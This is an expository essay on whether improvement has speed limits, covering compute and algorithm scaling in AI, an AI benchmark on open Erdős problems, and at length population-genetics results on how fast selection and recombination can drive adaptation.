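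*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computation to use them. Suppose a laboratory's algorithms and computation both stand at 100, and automated researchers raise the algorithms to 10,000. If the two multiply, capability increases a hundredfold. In the extreme case, it doesn't change until the laboratory gets more chips. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements help about equally at every scale. But a feedback loop that improves only software could run short of computation well before it reached the limit of what software can do.

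### What more training buys

During training, a language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. As training computation *C* increases, the loss roughly follows a power law:

loss = floor + *a* ÷ *C*<sup>*b*</sup>

Gundlach and colleagues use a floor of 1.9 nats per token, which is the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. Even a perfect reader couldn't predict some of what people write, because the next word might be somebody's name or yesterday's temperature.

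DeepMind's 2022 results imply that *b* is about 0.15. Doubling the computation then removes about 10% of the excess loss, the part above the floor. A model with a loss of 2.9 has an excess of 1, so one doubling brings it to about 2.8 and a second to about 2.71. Each doubling adds as much computation as all the training before it, but reduces the loss slightly less than the previous doubling did. Halving the excess takes about a hundred times as much computation, and cutting it to a tenth takes nearly five million times as much.

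A better algorithm can make the same improvement with less computation. One that halves the computation needed at every scale has exactly the same effect as doubling the computation, so on this curve it also removes 10% of the excess. An algorithm that increases the exponent *b* helps more. If *b* were 0.2, halving the excess would take about 32 times as much computation instead of 100 times.

The loss doesn't directly show what a model can do. A small improvement in average prediction could come from slightly better spelling or from working out the last line of a proof, and the second would matter much more to a mathematician. So reasoning may keep improving even where the loss curve flattens.

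### What more thinking time buys

A developer can also use more computation after training, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 model, introduced in September 2024, rose by roughly the same number of percentage points on a mathematics competition with each tenfold increase in this computation. That can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Open problems are a better test of long reasoning, since there are always harder ones to try.

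In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that seemed especially hard and interesting. All were open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

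GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. One solution cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16. At $300 per attempt, the cost per solved problem is about $10,000.

The experiment also accidentally shows what Astra could do with a larger budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software counted only about half the real cost, and Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra solved a third problem for $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom excluded from the score because it was over budget. In the same run, Astra therefore solved two problems at up to $300 and three at up to about $550, although it might have spent its budget differently if it had been given the true limit.

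The third problem, from 1931, is whether the largest of *n* whole numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup> if every subset of them has a different sum. Erdős thought it must, but Astra disproved this.

Adamczewski and Bloom then ran further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Counting all of these, Astra solved five of the 68 for more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. Part of the money went on solving the same problems again, so the rise from $10,000 each overstates the fall in returns. The cost of a solution also depended heavily on luck. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 other problems.

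More computation produced more solutions, but five successes are too few to show how the number of solutions grows with the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom say this still needs to be measured systematically.

The scores may also understate how well Astra reasons, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the test, describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines proved a known result that the 18-page version could cite.

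Results have changed more strikingly from one generation of models to the next than with the size of the computation budget. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that in early 2026, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of 1 to 2%, mostly on easier problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 hard ones. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. We can't use these proofs to extend the curve without knowing how much computation they took and how many attempts failed.

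### Telling a ceiling from diminishing returns

Diminishing returns can look very much like a limit. Suppose one model's loss starts at 2.9 and approaches a floor of 1.9, losing 10% of the excess with each doubling of computation. A second model's loss also starts at 2.9 but has no floor, and it shrinks by about 3.4% of its total value with each doubling. Both losses fall to 2.8 after one doubling, and after two they differ by less than 0.01. After ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much computation, the first is at 2.25 and the second at 2.04. A researcher with only enough computation for the first two doublings would have little chance of telling them apart.

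The equations fitted to training curves include a floor on prediction error, which no model has reached. This floor is a limit on predicting a certain kind of text. A model that reached it would still be unable to guess yesterday's temperature, and it might still be improving at mathematics.

Problem-solving tests can show a limit more directly. In 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, its older set of difficult mathematics problems, and added runs of several other models. Later runs added fewer newly solved problems. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* concluded that even a hundred more attempts wouldn't uncover many more problems that GPT-5 could solve. This apparent ceiling applied to the models of 2025, and newer models have since passed it.

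To find out whether a flat curve reflects a limit of the method or of the task, a researcher could give one model more computation until it stopped solving new problems, then try a different model or method with the same information. If the second solved more, the first limit came from the method. If many very different methods stopped at the same level, a limit in the task itself would be more likely, though a better method could still turn up later. In sorting, the best methods all need close to 18.5 million comparisons for a million items, and a proof explains why. The AI results so far show diminishing returns and some ceilings for particular models, but no common level at which better models stop improving.

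## How much natural selection can learn in a generation

Biologists have argued since the 1950s about whether evolution has a speed limit. Their argument is relevant to minds because natural selection is a search method simple enough to write as an equation, which has the same form as the rule a perfect reasoner would use to update its beliefs.

### Selection and Bayes' rule

Suppose a species has several variants of a gene. Each variant has a share of the population and a fitness, which is the average number of surviving offspring that its carriers leave. One generation of selection changes the share to

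new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is

new probability = old probability × probability of the data under the hypothesis ÷ average probability of the data

The table gives an example of each.

| | Beetles | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% green, 90% brown | 10% chance of measles, 90% of another illness |
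| Difference | Green beetles leave 3 surviving offspring, brown ones leave 1 | The test is positive in 60% of measles cases and 20% of the others |
| Average | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24 |
| After | 0.3 ÷ 1.2 = 25% green | 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 25% chance of measles |

In both cases the odds triple, a change of about 1.6 bits. *Bayesian inference and natural selection*, a post on a Harvard blog, describes both processes as guided searches.

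But a doctor can consider an illness she has never seen, while selection only changes the shares of variants that already exist. A useful variant's share stays at zero until a mutation happens to produce it. Selection also doesn't favor a variant that would help only in combination with a mutation that hasn't occurred yet.

Even a variant that helps immediately will probably disappear by chance while it is rare. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, uses a formula that gives a new mutation with a 3% advantage only about a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population. A mutation that does spread takes an average of 768 generations to do so in a population of 100,000. He compares this to Henry Ford having to sell each car to buy the parts for 1.01 more cars, with no investors and no imitators.

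### One bit per generation

Suppose each pair of parents has four children, and on average two of them survive to breed. If children are copies of their parents, a genome's share of the population can at most double in a generation, and it doubles only if every child with that genome survives. A genome that starts with a share of one in 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to take over, just as the questioner with 1,024 candidates needed at least ten answers. When half of the children die, selection supplies at most one bit per generation. If each pair has 16 children and two survive, the share can grow at most eightfold, which is three bits.

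The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane reached a similar limit in 1957 by counting deaths. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane’s Dilemma*, goes through the calculation. For a new variant to replace an old one, carriers of the old one have to die early or fail to breed. If the old variant has a share *q* and a disadvantage *s*, this happens to a fraction *sq* of the population in each generation. In a species with one copy of each gene, the total over the whole replacement is approximately

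cost = ln(1/*p*<sub>0</sub>)

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the new variant's starting share. If that share is one in 1,000, the cost is 6.9, so a population that stays at 1,000 has to lose about 6,900 individuals along the way. Stronger selection doesn't change the total, because it kills more individuals per generation but for fewer generations. For a starting share of one in 1,024, the cost is 6.93, or ten times ln 2. Haldane's cost is the number of bits in a different unit.

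Mammals have two copies of each gene, and selection must remove more individuals to complete a replacement if the old copy partly hides the effect of the new one. Haldane took 30 times the population size as a typical total. If selection can remove 10% of a population in each generation, one replacement takes 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 generations. Several replacements can overlap, but the average rate is still one per 300 generations.

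This rate seems very slow. Nelson allows at most 500,000 generations since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, enough for about 1,700 replacements in each line. But the two genomes differ at some 30 million single positions. Selection would have had to make 30 replacements per generation in each line to produce all these differences, so most of the differences probably spread by chance. Nelson says Haldane's cost was the main reason Motoo Kimura proposed his neutral theory, which holds that most genetic changes spread by chance.

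Selection can work on many genes at once if animals compete with one another rather than with an imaginary perfect animal. Nelson also gives an argument to the contrary from the biologist George Williams. Suppose 10,000 new variants are spreading, the average animal lacks 1,000 of them, and each one it lacks lowers its fitness by 1%. An animal with all 10,000 would then have to leave over 23,000 times as many offspring as the average one, which is absurd for a mammal. But no such animal would ever exist. If the animals lack each variant independently, the number they lack typically varies by only about 30 either way. An unusually lucky animal that lacks 940 would be about 1.8 times as fit as the average, a difference that is easily possible among mammals.

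Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, had already used deaths to calculate how much information a species gains through selection. He estimated the loss of fitness a species bears while replacing old variants at 0.199, or about 0.29 bits per generation. From this he estimated that higher animals had gained around 100 million bits, or roughly 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

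*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit Worden first published in 1995. If pairs have an average of *N* children, a species can gain at most about log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2) bits per generation. He counts information in the species' visible traits, not its DNA, and measures it by how much the variation in them narrows. A species gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or when the spread of its body weights halves. The limit covers all traits together, so he expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation.

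Worden uses this to argue that at most a few percent of the human brain's design is new and that the rest of the difference is more of the same circuits. Animals have had brains for about 100 million generations, which at a tenth of a bit per generation makes about 10 million bits. The human brain's rapid growth took less than 1% of that time. If he is right, a large gain in ability can come from very little new information.

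### What recombination changes

MacKay first worked out in 1999 that a species that mixes the genes of two parents can learn far faster than one whose children are copies. He explains this result in the textbook chapter "Why have sex?" (MacKay, 2002).

In his model, a genome has *G* sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In a simple version, each child inherits each site at random from one of its two parents, and the fitter half of the children survive. If half the sites start out good, the number of good sites varies from child to child with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. Keeping the fitter half of the children raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√*G*.

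For 100 million sites, the standard deviation is 5,000, so the average child gains about 4,000 good sites in one generation. With mutation alone, the gain would be at most about one. The sexual population can keep gaining good sites because each round of mixing produces some children with more of them than either parent. It could get nearly all the sites right in tens of thousands of generations, instead of the tens of millions needed with mutation alone.

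A puzzle from Wei Dai, a commenter under Yudkowsky's post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, helps to explain how killing half the children could correct 4,000 sites. Alice has to answer 10,000 true-or-false questions and knows nothing about any of them. Bob has the answer key but can send her only one bit. If he sends the answer to one question, her expected score rises from 5,000 to 5,000.5. If he tells her whether "true" or "false" is more common, she can give that answer every time and expect about 5,040. With 100 million questions, she would gain about 4,000 correct answers, as many as the sites corrected in MacKay's model. Each answer is only very slightly more likely to be right than before, so she hasn't received 4,000 bits.

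The puzzle explains the first generation but not the later ones. If we measure MacKay's sites as Worden measures eye colour, the population gains only about half a bit in the first generation. But by the time three-quarters of the sites are good, it gains several thousand bits per generation, so recombination does break the one-bit limit in this model. Wei Dai points out that choosing which half of a population dies takes far more than one bit, or about a million bits for a million children. A species that copies whole genomes can't use most of this information, because a good site spreads only with all the bad sites in the same genome. Recombination lets the good site spread without them.

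Real genes don't mix as freely as the model's sites, since genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. Hey (1998), in *Selfish Genes, Pleiotropy and the Origin of Recombination*, explains that this linkage makes selection less efficient. Watkins, in *Precision of adaptation*, agrees that sexual evolution can take in much more information than asexual evolution, but says that using this capacity requires genetic codes that spread information over many sites.

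### Does fitness add up?

Worden replied in 2022 that MacKay's result does not apply to any living species, because fitness is not a sum of independent contributions. A protein works only if it folds into the right shape, and the shape depends on its parts in a complicated way. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs an enzyme for every step, so one broken enzyme can make the others useless. Eyes and brains need even more parts to fit together.

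Worden gives the example of a fish that evolves an organ for sensing electric fields. Suppose the organ needs 40 bits of new design and raises fitness by 20%. The right combination is far too unlikely to appear all at once, so it evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. At the start of a stage, one fish in 16 has the right traits by chance, and it takes about 130 generations for half the fish to have them. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. He sees no way for sex to speed up the spread of each improvement.

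But sex can help by letting many improvements spread at once, even if none of them spreads faster. Suppose the same fish were gaining 1,000 improvements, each from a single variant that raises fitness by 2%. At Worden's pace, the improvements would together add about 30 bits per generation, while the standard deviation in fitness among the fish would be at most about a third. Worden also concedes that his proof for sexual species was not rigorous.

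MacKay claimed only that fitness is roughly additive for small changes. Nelson, who defends Haldane's limit, thinks most inherited differences in mammals' fitness are largely independent. The additive model therefore seems reasonable for adjustments to a body that already works, and Worden's objection is much stronger for new organs and proteins. Even where the model fits, a species can't gain thousands of bits per generation unless it has thousands of useful variants to select. Yudkowsky notes that we don't see species evolving anywhere near that fast.

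### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

In November 2007, Yudkowsky used the one-bit limit to calculate how much useful information a genome could hold. He started from the biologists' rule of "one mutation, one death", meaning that each new harmful mutation causes one death on average. A very harmful mutation kills its first carrier, while a slightly harmful one may spread to thousands before it kills anyone. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million per generation. If selection can remove only about one mutation per generation, he reasoned, it can protect at most about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

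Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check his rule, and the results contradicted it. Wei Dai rewrote the program and ran it with 1,000 sites and a mutation rate of 0.005 per site. The rule would allow about 200 good sites, but the population kept around 947.

Yudkowsky, in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, explains the mistake. One death can remove many mutations. If animals carry an average of *M* harmful mutations and mate at random, those in the worse half of the population carry about √*M* more than those in the better half. When an animal from the worse half dies, its death removes those extra mutations. The amount of information that selection can protect then grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate, not with the inverse. For a rate of one in 100 million, this would be around 10<sup>16</sup> bases, millions of times more than the human genome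 contains.

That figure assumes that the least fit half always dies, so it is far too high for real animals. Yudkowsky still thinks that evolution has some limit on speed and complexity, as biologists had argued long before him, but he no longer relies on his calculation.

### The spread of fitness

More recent work gives a speed limit that doesn't depend on counting bits. Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues (2023), in *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes*, start from the known result that

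rate of change of a trait's average ≤ spread of the trait × spread of fitness

where "spread" means standard deviation. If beetles' lengths have a spread of 1 millimetre and their fitness has a spread of 0.1 per generation, the average length can change by at most 0.1 millimetres per generation. It changes that fast only if length and fitness are perfectly correlated.

Hoshino and colleagues tighten this limit by separating selection from mutation. If selection alone would add 0.03 millimetres per generation, and mutation contributes a spread of 0.01 to fitness, the actual change must be between 0.02 and 0.04 millimetres. In their simulations, where selection was much stronger than mutation, the new limit was tighter than the old one early on, while the population was still changing quickly.

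The basic limit, in a version for separate generations, also holds for MacKay's population. Half the children have twice the average fitness and half have none, so relative fitness has a spread of 1. The number of good sites has a spread of 5,000, so the average can rise by at most 5,000, and it rises by about 4,000. Recombination works within this limit by restoring the variation that selection uses up.

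The basic inequality holds for any set of probabilities that changes over time, including a reasoner's beliefs. If all the hypotheses a reasoner takes seriously predict the data about equally well, the data can't change the reasoner's beliefs much.

### Peaks that are too far away

These limits all concern how much a population can change in one generation. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) considers how many steps a population may need to reach a local fitness peak. Biologists often picture evolution as a climb through a landscape in which height represents fitness, and a local peak is a genome that no single mutation can improve. They traditionally assumed that selection reaches such a peak fairly quickly unless something else interferes.

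Kaznatcheev shows that this is true only of easy landscapes. The effect of one gene often depends on which others are present, and this can make the climb to even a local peak impossibly long. It can happen even if the landscape never has two mutations that are each harmful alone but helpful together. A bacterium that managed one step per hour would need about 130 billion years to make a climb of 2<sup>50</sup> steps, more than nine times the age of the universe. Like an NP-hardness proof, Kaznatcheev's result shows that some cases are very hard, but not how common they are in nature.

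### Other ways to evolve

In his essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, Tim Tyler complains that Haldane, Worden and MacKay all leave out genetic engineering. An engineer can put a new gene into every seed of a crop at once, so replacing the old gene doesn't require the deaths Haldane counted. Tyler also objects that Worden and MacKay ignore culture and that MacKay's animals choose their mates at random. He expects the remaining limits to come mainly from how many experiments can run at the same time, and doesn't think evolution is close to an overall limit.

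Animals avoid part of the genetic limit by learning. A person who takes in 10 bits per second gets as much information in a tenth of a second as the one-bit limit allows a whole species to gain in a generation. In *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, Krakauer (2011) argues that learning evolved as a way past a limit on how fast selection can move information from the environment into the genome. But he also argues that organisms can't become more complex than the environment that selects them, even by learning.

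The one-bit limit is correct for populations that copy whole genomes, but only for that method of search. Recombination raises the limit even when the same number of children die, and brains and engineers can learn without waiting for deaths. An upper limit for every possible mind would have to hold for any method the mind used.

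## Whether larger populations evolve faster

A population of a million animals produces a thousand times as many mutations per generation as a population of a thousand. But Kimura showed in 1968 that the rate at which a species accumulates mutations with no effect on fitness doesn't depend on population size. For useful mutations, whether a larger population evolves faster depends on how common those mutations are and on whether the species reproduces sexually.

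### Mutations that make no difference

If each of the *N* animals in a population has two copies of a gene, the population has 2*N* copies. If each copy has a chance *u* of getting a neutral mutation in each generation, the population gets 2*N* × *u* new neutral mutations per generation on average.

Nearly all of them disappear by chance. After enough generations, every copy of the gene will descend from just one of the 2*N* copies that exist today. No copy has an advantage, so each has the same chance, 1/(2*N*), of being that ancestor. A new mutation starts out in a single copy, so this is also its chance of spreading to the whole population. The substitution rate, which is how many new mutations per generation go on to spread through the whole population, is therefore

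2*N* × *u* × 1/(2*N*) = *u*

If *u* is one in a million, a population of 1,000 gets a neutral mutation every 500 generations, and each mutation has a one in 2,000 chance of becoming fixed. A population of a million gets two per generation, each with a one in two million chance. Both populations average one substitution per million generations.

This can explain most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees, which selection was too slow to produce on Haldane's figures. With one copying error per 100 million bases, a genome of 3.1 billion bases gets about 31 mutations per generation. If nearly all of them are neutral, two lines that separated 500,000 generations ago should now differ at about 31 million positions. The actual number is around 30 million, though the close match is partly luck because the inputs are rough.

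*Counterbalancing the time-dependent effect on the human mitochondrial DNA molecular clock* argues that the substitution rate equals the mutation rate only if the population size, *N*, stays constant. But *N* cancels separately for the mutations that arise in each generation. A later change in population size affects when those mutations finish spreading but not how many eventually do.

The cancellation fails as soon as a mutation affects fitness. For organisms with one copy of each gene, *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics* gives the general formula

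substitution rate = *N* × *u* × (1 − e<sup>−2*s*</sup>) ÷ (1 − e<sup>−2*Ns*</sup>)

where *s* is the mutation's advantage, which is negative if the mutation is harmful. The table shows the substitution rate as a multiple of the mutation rate.

| Effect on fitness | Population of 1,000 | Population of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% better | 2.3 | 20 |
| 0.1% worse | 0.3 | 0.00000004 |

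Population size makes a difference in every row except the first. The larger population picks up slightly useful mutations almost nine times as fast and avoids nearly all the slightly harmful ones. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* explains that Tomoko Ohta extended Kimura's theory to cover such nearly neutral mutations.

Because the last two rows show opposite trends, a study that counts every genetic change could miss an effect on adaptation. For example, *Does effective population size affect rates of molecular evolution* compared mitochondrial DNA in pairs of host and parasite bee species and found no sign that population size mattered. The larger populations could still have adapted faster.

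### When useful mutations are rare

Yudkowsky writes that a useful mutation's chance of spreading to everyone ends up "not depending at all on population size". He is right about each mutation, but a larger population gets more useful mutations.

Haldane worked out this chance in 1927. Suppose each carrier of the mutation leaves 1 + *s* surviving offspring on average, with the number varying at random. Let *p* be the chance that a carrier's line survives. The line dies out only if the line of every one of its offspring dies out. If offspring numbers follow the usual random (Poisson) distribution, this means that

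1 − *p* = e<sup>−(1 + *s*)*p*</sup>

For small *s*, the solution is close to *p* = 2*s*. The population size doesn't appear in this formula because carriers are so rare at first that they compete almost entirely with animals that lack the mutation.

If each copy of the genome has a chance *u* of getting a useful mutation, the rate of useful substitutions is 2*N* × *u* × 2*s*, or 4*Nus*. Suppose *u* is one in 100 million and each useful mutation gives a 1% advantage. A population of 10,000 then gets a useful substitution every 250,000 generations, and a population of 100,000 gets one every 25,000 generations. The larger population adapts ten times as fast, so the rate of adaptation can depend on population size.

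A mutation takes only slightly longer to spread through a larger population. In Yudkowsky's example of a mutation with a 3% advantage, making the population five times as large raises the average time from 768 generations to 875. That difference hardly matters if useful mutations arrive tens of thousands of generations apart.

### When useful mutations compete

In a large population, a second useful mutation often appears before the first has finished spreading. Bacteria that simply copy themselves can't combine mutations from two different cells in one descendant, so at most one of the two mutations can spread to the whole population. Biologists call this competition clonal interference, and in very large populations it eliminates most useful mutations.

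In 2007, Desai and Fisher calculated how much competition between useful mutations slows adaptation, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*. In their main model, every useful mutation gives the same advantage *s*, the advantages add up, and each individual has a chance *U* of getting one per generation. In a population of size *N*, competition becomes important when *N* × *U* reaches about 1/ln(*Ns*). If *s* is 0.01 and *U* is 0.00001, this happens at a population of around 20,000.

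In a population of a million, one new useful mutation then survives the early risk of extinction every ten generations, but each needs about 900 generations to spread. Around 90 rivals would also survive that early risk in that time. Most would still die out later, because a mutation in a cell of average fitness usually loses to lineages that are already fitter.

For large populations, Desai and Fisher's approximation for the rate at which fitness increases is

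speed = *s*<sup>2</sup> × [2 ln(*Ns*) − ln(*s*/*U*)] ÷ [ln(*s*/*U*)]<sup>2</sup>

Dividing this by *s* gives the number of improvements per generation. The table compares the results with those for mutations that never compete with each other. It uses the same values of *s* and *U*, and the simpler formula *N* × *U* × *s* for the smallest population, where competition is negligible.

| Population | Time per improvement without competition | Time per improvement with competition |
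|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 generations | 10,000 generations |
| 1 million | 10 generations | 410 generations |
| 1 billion | 0.01 generations | 190 generations |

Adaptation becomes about 24 times faster when a population grows from a thousand to a million individuals, but only 2.2 times faster when it grows from a million to a billion.

The previous section's limit on the spread of fitness helps explain why. Selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the square of that spread. A population a thousand times larger contains more extreme individuals, but in this example the spread grows only from 0.49% to 0.73%.

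A higher mutation rate can speed up adaptation more than a larger population can. By the same formula, the population of a million would adapt 2.7 times as fast if *U* were ten times higher. The actual gain would be smaller, because harmful mutations, which the formula leaves out, would also become more common.

Real mutations also differ in how useful they are. In *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations*, Wilke assumed that small benefits are common and large ones exponentially rarer. In his model the substitution rate can't exceed the average benefit of a new useful mutation, so if the average is 1%, there is at most one substitution per 100 generations. Fitness still rises faster in larger populations because the mutations that take over have larger benefits.

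With the same supply of useful mutations as before, Wilke's formulas give one substitution every 220 generations in a population of a million and one every 150 in a population of a billion. The average benefit per substitution rises from about 6% to 13.5%, so overall the larger population adapts about three times as fast.

Wilke expects that the speed of evolution would reach an upper limit if no mutations had large benefits. But in Desai and Fisher's model, all mutations have the same benefit and the speed still keeps growing as the population grows, because lineages can collect several useful mutations before any of them has spread to the whole population. Wilke's formulas leave this out, and his own simulations suggest that it matters. When useful mutations were common, the formulas predicted too few substitutions and too large an average benefit, but the two errors cancelled and the predicted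 speed was about right.

### No upper bound, in theory

Biologists have disagreed about whether the speed of adaptation approaches a limit as an asexual population grows. Barton and Coe suggested in 2009 that it does. Yu, Etheridge and Cuthbertson (2010), in *Asymptotic Behavior of the Rate of Adaptation*, proved that in their model it doesn't. For any positive number *δ*, however small, the speed in a sufficiently large population is at least of the order of

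(log *N*)<sup>1 − *δ*</sup>

This holds even if only a tiny fraction of mutations are useful, as long as the fraction is above zero. The proof assumes that every mutation occurs at a new site in the genome, so the population never runs out of possible improvements, but a real genome has a finite number of sites.

The growth is also so slow that a real population would run into practical limits first. If Desai and Fisher's formula held for populations of any size, adapting ten times as fast as the population of a billion would take more than 10<sup>58</sup> individuals, while the Earth contains only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms.

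Population size can matter much more when populations are small. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, some small populations became less fit over time because harmful mutations accumulated faster than useful ones could offset them. Larger populations with the same mutation rates improved. In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) observed such a decline in very small populations of viruses that infect bacteria. The decline eventually stopped, mainly because useful mutations became far more common as fitness fell.

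Chance also affects which individuals reproduce. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which the best performers reproduce, but performance depends partly on luck. The speed of adaptation grows roughly in proportion to log *N* or to the square root of log *N*, depending on how quickly large mutations and large strokes of luck become rare. Going from a million to a billion individuals would therefore make adaptation about 50% faster in the first case and 22% faster in the second. Letting fewer individuals reproduce speeds up adaptation only to a point, after which selection mostly favors the lucky ones.

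### Species that mix their genes

Sex lets two useful mutations that arose in different animals end up in the same descendant. If genes mixed completely in every generation, the speed of adaptation would again rise nearly in proportion to population size. In a model of such mixing in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (Weissman and Barton, 2012), a population whose fitness would rise by 10% per generation without interference still gains about 9%.

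In real species, linkage between neighbouring genes slows evolution. Biologists measure distances along a chromosome in centimorgans, and two genes one centimorgan apart become separated in about 1% of an animal's eggs or sperm. A useful mutation close to a harmful one, or to a version of a gene that a better version is replacing, can therefore disappear before recombination separates them.

Weissman and Barton calculated how much this reduces the substitution rate. If *d*<sub>0</sub> is the number of useful substitutions per 100 centimorgans per generation that would happen without interference, the actual number is approximately

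*d* = *d*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (1 + 2*d*<sub>0</sub>)

When *d*<sub>0</sub> is 0.01, the actual rate is 0.0098, so interference hardly matters. When *d*<sub>0</sub> is 1, the actual rate is 0.33. A population a thousand times larger would raise *d*<sub>0</sub> to 1,000, but the actual rate would still be just under 0.5, or about one useful substitution per centimorgan every 200 generations.

This result comes closest to a ceiling that a larger population can't raise, but it isn't absolute. The formula assumes that the interference from different mutations adds up, and in simulations the rate rose above 0.5 when *d*<sub>0</sub> was very high, though only very slowly. The ceiling also depends on how much recombination a species has, so doubling the total length of its chromosomes in centimorgans would double the number of useful substitutions allowed. It limits how many mutations spread but doesn't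 limit how much each one helps.

The human genome is about 3,500 centimorgans long, so the formula would allow up to 17.5 useful substitutions per generation. This is more than 5,000 times Haldane's estimate of one per 300 generations. The figure is optimistic because the model has no harmful mutations and never runs out of useful ones. Even so, it is below the 30 per generation that selection would have needed to produce all the differences between humans and chimpanzees.

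### Experiments with microbes

In 1999 de Visser and colleagues measured how quickly the bacterium *E. coli* adapted at two population sizes and three mutation rates. Population size and mutation rate each varied by a factor of about 100. According to Wilke, changing either one had very little effect on the speed of adaptation, except at the lowest mutation rate. This fits the theory that large populations lose most of their useful mutations.

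The results looked more like a hard limit than the slow increase that Wilke's model predicts. But two population sizes are too few to distinguish the two, and the highest mutation rate may have produced so many harmful mutations that they slowed adaptation.

The speed of evolution could also level off for other reasons. Pepin and Wichman (2008), in *Experimental evolution and genome sequencing reveal variation in levels of clonal interference*, point out that a population may have few useful mutations available. They also cite an experiment in which large yeast populations kept adapting without slowing down. To look directly for competition between mutations, they let nine populations of a virus evolve and sequenced several individuals from each.

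Pepin and Wichman found competing lineages of viruses in most of the populations that had plenty of calcium, but in none of those where calcium was scarce, perhaps because that environment offered fewer ways to improve. In one population, six of the ten viruses sampled halfway through had one mutation, and two others had a different one. By the end, all ten sampled viruses had the second mutation and none had the first. The populations were all of similar size, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of size, but it does show that lineages don't always compete in large populations.

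To test whether competition between lineages slows adaptation, Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, gave *E. coli* a loop of DNA that lets the bacteria exchange genes. If so, exchanging genes should help most when useful mutations are common. The benefit was about three times as large at a high mutation rate as at a low one. Cooper also found the same useful mutation in six of the high-mutation populations, and it took longer to spread in those that couldn't exchange genes.

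### A model of immune cells

B cells, the immune cells that make antibodies, evolve inside the body during an infection. They divide, mutate, and compete to bind to the pathogen. *Optimizing Evolution Under Cyclic Selection* (Hou, Scheibner and Wingreen, 2026) simulated this process with 1,024 cells, about the right order of magnitude for one of the sites where it occurs. In the simplest version, the cells divide once, each gets a random number of mutations, and the fitter half survive.

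Hou and colleagues found that the speed of adaptation was roughly proportional to the number of cells at a low mutation rate of 0.004 per division, but hardly depended on the number of cells at a rate of 0.4. Their main question was whether the frequency of selection matters. At the best mutation rate, adaptation was almost as fast with selection after every six divisions as with selection after every division.

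The reason is how long it takes for one of the fittest cells to improve further. At the low mutation rate, their descendants usually fill the whole population before this happens, so a larger population provides more chances for the next improvement. At the high mutation rate, the next improvement arises while the fittest cells are still a small minority, so a larger population would not have made it arise sooner.

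The speed of adaptation depends even less on population size in the B-cell model than in Desai and Fisher's model, where the fittest individuals multiply faster the further they are ahead of the average. In the B-cell model, a cell that is certain to survive still leaves only two descendants per division, so being further ahead doesn't help it. Adaptation in the simulation is therefore nearly independent of population size, but only when useful mutations are common and selection is perfectly accurate. In the body, luck also affects which B cells survive.

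### Comparing animals

Researchers can't run such experiments on whales or ants for thousands of generations, but they can estimate past adaptation from genomes. *Is adaptation limited by mutation?* (Rousselle, Simion and colleagues, 2020) compared 50 species from ten animal groups, including primates, ants, mussels and fruit flies. It used genetic diversity within each species as a stand-in for population size, since larger populations tend to be more diverse.

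Their method relies on Kimura's result that neutral changes accumulate at a rate that doesn't depend on population size. Some DNA changes alter a protein and others are silent. If the silent changes are neutral, their rate provides a baseline. Suppose protein changes between species are 20% as common as silent ones, while the variation within species suggests that they would be only 15% as common without adaptation. The estimated rate of adaptive change is then the difference, 5% of the silent rate.

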